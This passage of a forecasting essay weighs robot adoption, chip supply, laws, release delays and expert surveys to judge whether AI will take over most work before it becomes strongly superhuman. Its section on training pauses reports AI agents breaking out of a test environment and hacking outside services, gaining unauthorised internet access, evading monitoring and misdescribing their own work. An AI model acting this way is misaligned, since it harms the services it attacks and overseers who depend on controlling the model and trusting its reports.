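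The argument ranks skills by difficulty but gives no dates. Erdil also counted long-term planning among the hard skills. His example was Claude, which had learned from published guides how to get through the video game *Pokémon Red* but took about 72 hours to find its way out of one area. By November 2026 the best agents could manage week-long tasks, at least on METR's fairly tidy tests. This suggests that AI can soon acquire even a skill that is hard for it.

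### Data, mistakes and manufacturing

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of how people move their hands. Developers therefore pay people to operate robots by remote control and train models on the recordings. A thousand people doing this full-time would produce about two million hours of recordings a year. By comparison, reading a trillion words aloud would take about 110 million hours, and leading language models train on many trillions of words, though an hour of robot data contains more information than an hour of speech. Developers can also use simulations and ordinary video, but simulators represent cloth and liquids poorly, and a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how tightly they grip it.

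Practice is also slower and more expensive in the physical world. A robot learning to load a dishwasher has to wait for each plate to move, and someone has to replace the plates it breaks. Mistakes can be much harder to undo, as when a care home robot lets a resident fall. Even harmless errors take up people's time. If a robot handles 2,000 parts in a shift and drops one in every 200, somebody has to help it ten times.

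Finally, every additional robot needs its own motors, battery and sensors, whereas a company can copy software almost for free. This may matter less than it seems, because a capable robot could be very profitable. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor costing $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked half as fast as a person for 40 hours a week would take about a year, not counting repairs and installation. Plenty of firms would still buy it, so the main obstacle at present is robots' limited abilities.

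### How much work needs a body?

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used surveys of working conditions to classify American occupations. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day. They found that 37% of jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The share of such jobs was lower in poorer countries. They consider the 37% an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

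If we treat the 46% as the cognitive part of the economy, AI would reach deep integration when it did 23% of all work by wage value. Even if AI did everything in those jobs, it would be doing just under half of all work. The 46% isn't an exact measure of cognitive work, because many jobs that require a person on site also include some. For example, a hospital ward manager has to be in the building, but an AI elsewhere could draw up the nurses' rota.

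An analysis for Epoch AI therefore looked at individual tasks, using the language model GPT-4o to label every task in the US government's occupational database. It classified 34% as tasks that could be done remotely. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, which suggests that AI without a body could take over part of many jobs but the whole of few. One reason for the difference from Dingel and Neiman may be that people accepted lower standards for remote services during the pandemic. The author checked only a small sample of GPT-4o's labels by hand.

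Epoch AI then estimated how much the economy would grow if AI did all remote work. The model has the same form as the one for chips and researchers, with different weights:

Y = (0.34R^ρ + 0.66N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of work that people must do in person, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. R and N both start at 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

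Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

If AI makes remote work almost unlimited, the first term disappears and output can rise only to N/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level if nobody changes jobs. Epoch AI assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person work, which raises N to 1.26 and output to 1.9 times its old level. Output then stops growing until somebody finds a way to do more physical work.

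When σ is 10, AI can easily make up for a shortage of physical work. The same formula gives about a 30-fold increase in output if remote work grows 100-fold, and about 300-fold if it grows 1,000-fold. Epoch AI considers growth of more than tenfold more likely than a doubling, mainly because of the pandemic, when about a third of American workers moved to remote work yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from people leaving the workforce. Estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other also mostly lie between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias.

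The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high elasticity. Accountants who began working from home kept doing the same work, which tells us little about whether more accounting could make up for a missing bricklayer. The jobs that moved home were also the easiest to move, and government spending supported output. Dingel and Neiman themselves warned, in an article for the research network CEPR, that jobs people can do at home probably complement the ones they can't. Even if the elasticity is high today, it could fall as AI becomes abundant, because firms would use AI first where it easily replaces physical work. While robots remain scarce, roughly a doubling therefore seems more plausible than a 30-fold increase.

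Both estimates assume that AI has already taken over all remote work, so neither is a forecast for the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the partial automation of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

### What robots were doing in late 2026

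Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. These robots are programmable arms. For decades engineers had to specify each of their movements in advance, so most of the 5 million do useful work but can't switch to a different job.

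In 2025, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots for use outside factories, 24% more than in 2024, according to IFR. About 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. If shipments kept growing at that rate, they would double in a little over three years.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI doing skilled physical work among the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had commercial services in 13 American metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026. It doesn't publish detailed fleet numbers, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), equal to roughly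 a sixth of the area in Bloomberg's September estimates.

Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). With at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo averaged no more than about 24 rides per car per day. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the number of rides is weak evidence of whether the service is profitable.

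The consequences of errors have apparently slowed the automation of driving more than manufacturing has. Waymo has to test each new area and persuade regulators and the public that its cars are safe. Its cars also need special sensors and computers, but the supply of cars probably isn't what limits its growth, since the world's factories build about 90 million a year.

Most of the excitement about robots is about general-purpose machines, especially humanoids. Binder notes that AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But a video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show that it can fold shirts all day in a laundry. Better evidence would be records of how many hours robots work for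 paying customers and how often a person has to step in. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids in factories have to compete with conventional machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, and those meant to fill labour shortages need human-level dexterity and productivity.

Investors' enthusiasm for humanoids may also be meeting resistance. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reports in *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı* that the robot maker Boston Dynamics has dropped its plan to go public, and that Chinese regulators are cautious about letting humanoid companies do so. The newspaper takes this as a sign of a growing gap between humanoids and the industrial robots already at work. This evidence is only indirect, because a company can postpone a share sale for reasons unrelated to its robots.

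### Robots that build robots

The main argument that physical work won't lag for long is that AI could set off an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines become able to reproduce themselves without human labour. In the third, machines would assemble products with atomic precision, which nobody can yet do on an industrial scale.

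The first phase needs no robots. An AI could watch through a technician's headset camera, identify a faulty pump and explain how to replace it, so someone with a few weeks' training could do much of an experienced engineer's work. AI could also redesign the factory and order its parts. Output would rise, but the number of workers would still limit it.

The second phase removes that limit. Today, new factories add little output without workers to staff them. If an economy can also build its workers, doubling both the workers and the machines should roughly double output. This principle is called constant returns to scale, and 80,000 Hours says it is widely accepted in economics. Growth of this kind doesn't depend on new ideas, which may be why Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for self-improvement stronger in industry than in software.

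Binder estimates the speed of such an economy from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but that there is no superintelligence and production methods stay as they were in 2017. He finds that an automated economy could double its physical output about once a year if it reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. These rates describe an economy that already has its robots. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its overall production, partly because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

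The existing stock of industrial robots shows how much the doubling time matters. At 9% growth a year, it doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.09 ≈ 8 years

Suppose the economy needed a billion robots to take over most physical work. Getting there from 5 million would take about 7.6 doublings.

| How long each doubling takes | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|
| 8 years, as at present | 61 years |
| 2 years | 15 years |
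| 4 years, then 2, then 1 year each | 12 years |
| 1 year | 8 years |

The billion is only an illustration, and counting from today's robot arms is generous because few of them could do general work. But production wouldn't have to grow from the existing robot industry alone. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched over, as American car factories switched to military aircraft in the Second World War. Even at the lower rate, they would make a billion robots in ten years.

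Whether AI could control all these machines is less certain. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a hook that has two rigid fingers. But in both cases a human brain was in control, using skills that are hard to reproduce according to Moravec's paradox. Binder replies that AI capable of every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would need spatial reasoning and real-time control anyway. That may be true, but AI needs to do only half of cognitive work to reach deep integration. It could write contracts, settle claims and manage supply chains long before it could be trusted with physical work such as welding.

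Binder also argues that tasks robots can't do would slow growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument works for tasks people can learn quickly, but it is less convincing for skills such as maintaining the machines that make advanced chips, because a former insurance clerk can't take over that work within a few weeks, even with an AI giving instructions.

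Regulation and slow diffusion could also delay robots. Binder thinks they couldn't stop an industrial explosion, because some country or US state would eventually allow it and become much richer. He calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error next to the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether robots will transform the economy, but a few years could easily decide whether AI becomes strongly superhuman before or after it takes over most work.

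### People would still maintain the machines

AI could do much of an electricity company's office work while people still repaired its turbines. It could forecast demand, order spare parts, schedule maintenance and tell each crew where to go. Chip factories and data centres could work the same way, with AI doing the planning while people replaced pumps, cables and failed processors. An economy like this could meet the definition of deep integration even though every important machine in it depended on people to maintain and repair it.

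Full integration would therefore probably come after strongly superhuman AI, even if deep integration came before it. Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AI that matches professionals at all cognitive work, while Binder thinks that building enough robots to double overall production would take several years from about the same point. Full integration could come first only if AI stayed roughly human-level for something like a decade while robots multiplied, or if robots improved much faster than they have so far. If strongly superhuman AI did come first, it might speed up the remaining integration by designing better robots and factories.

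The lag in physical work could also affect which of the first two thresholds AI reaches first. If better AI requires many more chips, a shortage of builders and electricians to put up the factories, data centres and power lines would slow progress in capability and give offices more time to reorganise around weaker AI. If better software is enough, the lag matters much less. 80,000 Hours argues that AI without robots would eventually run into limits, but only once additional intelligence stopped being useful, perhaps when everybody had the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every decision. AI could be strongly superhuman well before that.

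AI would still need people for physical work after it no longer needed office staff, which affects whether people could still stop it. Physical work might even become more valuable during the build-out. 80,000 Hours expects wages to rise at first for jobs AI can't yet do, including many manual ones, and Binder thinks more people might go to work in factories while the boom lasts.

This wouldn't last forever if robots kept improving. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In his model of an economy with AGI, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. Repairing power stations and chip factories is bottleneck work, while singing at a wedding is supplementary. Long before the last repair job disappeared, AI might depend on only a fairly small group of technicians, many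 of them taking instructions from AI.

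## What could slow capability or adoption and so change the order?

In 2026, developers kept some models from the public and interrupted the training of others. The illustrative race left out such delays, because it assumed that firms can use each AI system as soon as it is built and that developers never stop work. Developers also had too few chips for everything they wanted to do, and in some professions the law limited what their customers could let AI decide.

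### Models the public can't use yet

When a developer withholds a finished model, its capability exists before the economy can use it. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra to that decision.

One to two months is a reasonable estimate of the delay between OpenAI having Astra and releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own risk scale. OpenAI launched the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers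 would follow within days. An earlier version must have existed in July, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of Astra's training after a security incident that month, but that version was only partly trained and not ready for release.

The next version took longer. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also been dissatisfied with how GPT-6.1 described its work to users.

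Restrictions on particular functions can last much longer. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions for trusted testers, and it tightened the default limits again with GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that the new model is less useful to customers for permitted security work.

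For most other work, the delays were too short to matter much. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about half in two months, so customers are using AI that is slightly out of date. In the illustrative race, AI can do all cognitive work a year before it becomes strongly superhuman, so a release delay of up to a year wouldn't change the break-even time. With a two-year delay, firms would have to go from handing over 10% of automatable work to 90% in about six years, instead of eight, for integration to come first.

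Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a two-year delay in releasing a model less likely. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, down from its late 2024 estimate of about a year. Both estimates predate the 2026 models, and the lag may be longer than average in the skill that a developer is withholding. Still, a company that held back a generally useful model for two years would probably lose customers to free alternatives.

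A developer can also keep using a model for research while customers wait for it, which helps capability more than adoption. OpenAI has put some limits on such internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. Infobae reports that before using the model more widely in-house, OpenAI tested its behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system called Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

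### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August, and it restarted that run ten days later.

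The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so this pause lasted at most eleven days.

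Both pauses had ended by mid-November, but calls for a slower pace continued. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole industry should coordinate on "shared safety standards", though his company was acting alone. In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed with the aim. But Bloomberg also describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing fiercely for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to go public.

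A pause in training gives adoption time to catch up only if customers can keep using existing models. They could during OpenAI's two-week pause in August, when work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the illustrative race, the break-even time is twice the time left before strongly superhuman AI, so a one-year pause would raise it from eight years to ten, while a two-week pause would add only a month. If developers also withdrew the models already on sale, adoption would stop too, and firms that had reorganised around those models would be warier of relying on AI again.

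Even these figures assume that every company pauses. If only the leading company pauses, the frontier is delayed by no more than the time its closest rival is behind, because that rival soon catches up and moves ahead. The leading company may also lose less time than the pause lasts. OpenAI kept running smaller training experiments in August, and its researchers could prepare the next large run in the meantime.

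Safety measures that stay in place after a pause also slow research. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that applied to all of a company's research, the same chips could do about 17% less of it (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). At the rate Tadepalli used, with AI becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, better software would make up for this in

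ln 1.2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.2 years

or about ten weeks. This is a one-off loss, unless the share of computing power that goes on monitoring keeps rising as models become more capable.

The incidents behind the pauses could also slow adoption. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found a way for agents to avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. An insurer deciding whether to let an agent pay claims unsupervised would have good reason to wait for that verification.

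### Chips and power

Training a model and serving customers use much of the same hardware, so in the short run an AI company that does more of one has to do less of the other. Training Astra used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios. But customers' payments help the company buy more chips, so over time the two support each other.

Amodei explained both effects to Patel with a simplified example. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than the company expected when it ordered the computing power, researchers get the spare chips but profit falls. If demand is higher, profit rises but researchers get fewer chips.

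The middle column of the table is Amodei's example. The other two columns apply the same ratios to weaker and stronger demand. The last two rows assume that the company again spends two-thirds of its revenue on computing power and uses half of that for research.

| $ billion | Weak demand | Expected demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for customers | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Computing power for research | 70 | 50 | 30 |
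| Revenue | 90 | 150 | 210 |
| Profit | −10 | 50 | 110 |
| Next purchase of computing power | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Research's half of it | 30 | 50 | 70 |

When demand is weak, researchers at first have more than twice as much computing power as they would if demand were strong, but after the next purchase of computing power they have less than half as much. Slow adoption can therefore help capability get further ahead for a year or two and then slow it down. The extra computing power early on also helps less than its size suggests, because results improve only with the logarithm of computing power. Amodei says that raising research's share of computing power from 50% to 70% would produce only a slightly better model.

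Amodei orders chips cautiously because he fears bankruptcy if customers adopt AI slowly or the technology arrives late. A company that expected AI with the ability of Nobel laureates in mid-2027, and ordered enough chips for it, would be ruined if that AI came a year later. Patel objected that a company with such an AI wouldn't need to wait for customers, since it could use the AI to do research or start its own businesses. Amodei replied that a company without revenue couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's computing power. His reply is persuasive if the company needs ever more chips, but less so if it could reach strongly superhuman AI by improving software on the chips it already has.

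Electricity may become the tighter limit. In a rough mental estimate, Amodei said the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, and he expected that to roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. For comparison, the whole United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. He also pointed out that computing power can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10% or 20% a year, the growth he thinks AI might bring.

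A shortage of chips or power could delay integration more than capability, because deep integration means running AI in offices everywhere, while a single system in one data centre could be strongly superhuman. 80,000 Hours estimated that existing data centres could do the work of millions of mid-level engineers if models were good enough. Half of the world's cognitive work probably occupies hundreds of millions of people, so AI would need roughly a hundred times as much capacity to do it. If the supply of chips triples and software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, capacity would grow 7.5-fold a year and reach that level in a little over two years. If the supply of chips grew by only 50% a year, with the same software gains, it would take about three and a half years.

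A limited chip supply would cause a delay of little more than a year, so it is unlikely on its own to keep AI only partly integrated for decades. It would also delay capability if better AI required much larger training runs. Serving customers still seems to be getting cheaper. Outside developers pay 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than they did for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says the new model needs less output to do demanding tasks.

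### Laws on what AI may decide

Some laws slow adoption by requiring a person to make or review a decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without human involvement. Exceptions include decisions to which the person explicitly consents, but in that case the company must let them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

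California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect on 1 January 2025. It allows health insurers to use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

Licensing and liability also slow adoption. In most places only a qualified lawyer can represent a client in court, and whoever signs a document is responsible for it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. A law firm can have AI write its briefs, but someone has to check them, which limits how many the firm can file.

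These rules limit what AI may decide much more than how much work it can do. Suppose a California insurer receives 100 requests for treatment and AI finds that 85 clearly qualify. The Act doesn't stop the insurer from letting AI approve those 85, so physicians need to examine only the other 15, and AI can prepare those files for them. AI might then do well over half the work, measured by wages, while people still made every decision to refuse treatment.

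Such rules could still delay deep integration by keeping in place people who could take the work back, such as the physicians who decide on refusals. This depends on the physicians exercising real judgement. If each has to approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day, they may comply with the law but gradually lose the skill it was meant to preserve.

The same rules barely affect AI companies' use of AI in their own research. An agent that rewrites training software doesn't make decisions about anyone's medical treatment or hiring, and nobody needs a licence to do AI research. Rules on use therefore mainly slow adoption. They could also slow capability by reducing what hospitals, law firms and employers spend on AI, but customers in other industries, such as software, would still pay for it.

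### Which combinations favour each order

Capability is most likely to come first if rules on use are strict and AI companies can make most of their progress through better software. The rules would then slow integration, while lost revenue would do little to slow research. Suppose the rules permanently reserved 40% of automatable work for people, and firms began by handing over 10% of the remaining work. To reach half of all work by year 4, AI would have to be doing five-sixths of that remaining work by then, so the break-even time in the illustrative race would fall from eight years to about 4.6. Offsetting that would take a pause in development of nearly three years. Long delays before release would favour capability further, particularly if open-weight models also fell behind.

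Integration is most likely to come first if developers agree to pause training but keep selling the models they have, and if customers can get enough chips to run them. The pause may not need to be long. At the recent rate of adoption in the United States, AI would be doing 45% of the work when strongly superhuman AI arrived in year 4. A six-month pause would be just enough to raise that to half, if depth of use within firms grew as quickly as the number of firms using AI.

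A chip shortage makes AI more likely to take over most work before it becomes strongly superhuman, but only if AI progress depends on ever larger training runs, which customers have to pay for. If better software is enough for progress, the shortage makes the reverse order more likely, because a company could give its chips to its own researchers and leave customers waiting.

A long pause would do more than the other forces to help integration come first, but it is also the hardest to arrange because every leading developer would have to take part. OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026, for less than a month in total.

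## What do forecasters expect?

Forecasters have often predicted what AI will be able to do, but far less often how much work it will do. Hardly anyone has given dates for both deep integration and strongly superhuman AI, so the closest substitute is to pair forecasts of AI's abilities with forecasts of its use, ideally from the same people.

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The results seem to show a very long wait between AI being able to do all work and AI doing it. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, the median forecasts were 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations (Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

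AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The medians were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap shrank from 69 years to 56, mostly because researchers moved the date for occupations 18 years earlier.

Both questions are about what is feasible, so the definitions don't support treating the gap as the time the economy would need to adopt AI. In AI Impacts' wording, full automation arrives when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and a consistent forecaster would never give a later date for occupations than for tasks.

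Going by the definitions, the whole gap comes from the wording or from how respondents interpreted it. The survey team said it didn't know the cause, but that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi suggests that respondents may instead have expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Some of them would then have been predicting adoption even though the question was about ability, but nobody has measured how many. Sarma and colleagues note that even a single definition gets different dates under different framings, so changing "tasks" to "occupations" could plausibly move the median further.

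*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says the two questions went to different participants, so the 69-year gap isn't any individual's forecast of a delay. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers and giving a range. It gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103.

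The latest survey's sample and age are also reasons for caution. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The researchers were drawn from six leading publication venues, where the biggest AI companies now publish less, so those companies' staff are probably underrepresented. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

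### Panels, economists and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel called LEAP, made up of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's survey of April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

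In an earlier round, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. If growth follows a logistic curve, that share would take about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%, the slower pace in the illustrative race, and would reach half by about 2035. Assisting with work is much less than doing it, but firms would then have another 15 years to delegate more before AGI, which isn't expected until 2050. These forecasts therefore leave plenty of time for integration to come first, though the panel didn't predict that it would.

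Some of the panel's results are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected this after criticism, because it had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say that reality most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert certain that progress would be slower could still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

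The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to become substantially more capable by 2030, but expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

The economists also forecast the share of American adults who would be working or looking for work in 2050. The share was 62.6% in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* puts their forecast at 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid, only about four percentage points lower. But their range for rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%, so they were far from certain that jobs would survive. Employment is also an imperfect measure of integration, which can happen without mass job losses.

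In July 2026, the question list on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, showed the first "weakly general" AI arriving in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Both forecasts are about what a single system can do, and the later one includes a robotics requirement. They therefore don't indicate how long AI would take to go from general to strongly superhuman.

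In October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both AGI and superintelligence. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. The researchers were more cautious about superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as AI considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields. About 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25. The survey was small, and some respondents must have had a fairly low standard for superintelligence, since 6% said it already existed.

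### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates and expects AI research to be automated first. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought AI would need to handle year-long rather than three-year programming tasks with 80% reliability (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland and colleagues moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

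The November revision was much larger. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Such a system would presumably also be an automated coder. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland and colleagues give no new median for superintelligence, but their estimates of the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

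If these forecasters are right, AI has almost no chance of taking over most work before it becomes strongly superhuman. At the recent rate of adoption, only about 37% of American firms would be using AI at all by the end of 2027.

The group used several methods, which put the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company producing that estimate, Mother Jones reports, and one sceptic complained that the published version "is missing too much". Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. Either something very surprising had happened or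 the model was wrong. The group couldn't firmly establish why the result differed so much from the forecast, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates as well as the old ones.

In thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In 2018, Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before stronger AI arrived. He now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones describes such short time frames as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

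### Similar dates, different orders

In an Epoch AI podcast in early 2025, Ege Erdil gave a median of about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job. He expected economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years running only about five years after that, or about 35 years away. Matthew Barnett, on the same podcast, expected that growth in 10 to 15 years.

Erdil and Barnett give different dates, but both expect the growth to come from ordinary work. Barnett finds Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data center" misleading. According to Erdil, the dates Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, gave in a 2023 discussion were close to Barnett's. But in November 2026 she warned about a feedback loop in AI research that could quickly produce systems able to overpower humanity.

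People who agree on a date can still disagree on whether AI will take over most work before it becomes strongly superhuman. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match professionals at all cognitive work in 2035, and both think firms take nine years to go from handing over 10% of automatable work to 90%.

The first forecast is that AI will become useful for one kind of job after another, so firms will reach 10% in 2030, and AI will do about 56% of cognitive work in 2035. If strongly superhuman AI takes until 2040, AI will have taken over most cognitive work before then.

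The second forecaster expects AI to be of little use for whole jobs until 2034, when it does 10% of the work at firms. They expect automated research to produce strongly superhuman AI in 2036, when AI is doing only about 23% of the work. The forecasters disagree about how useful AI will be before 2035 and how quickly it will improve afterwards. Surveying them only about when AI will match professionals would miss both disagreements.

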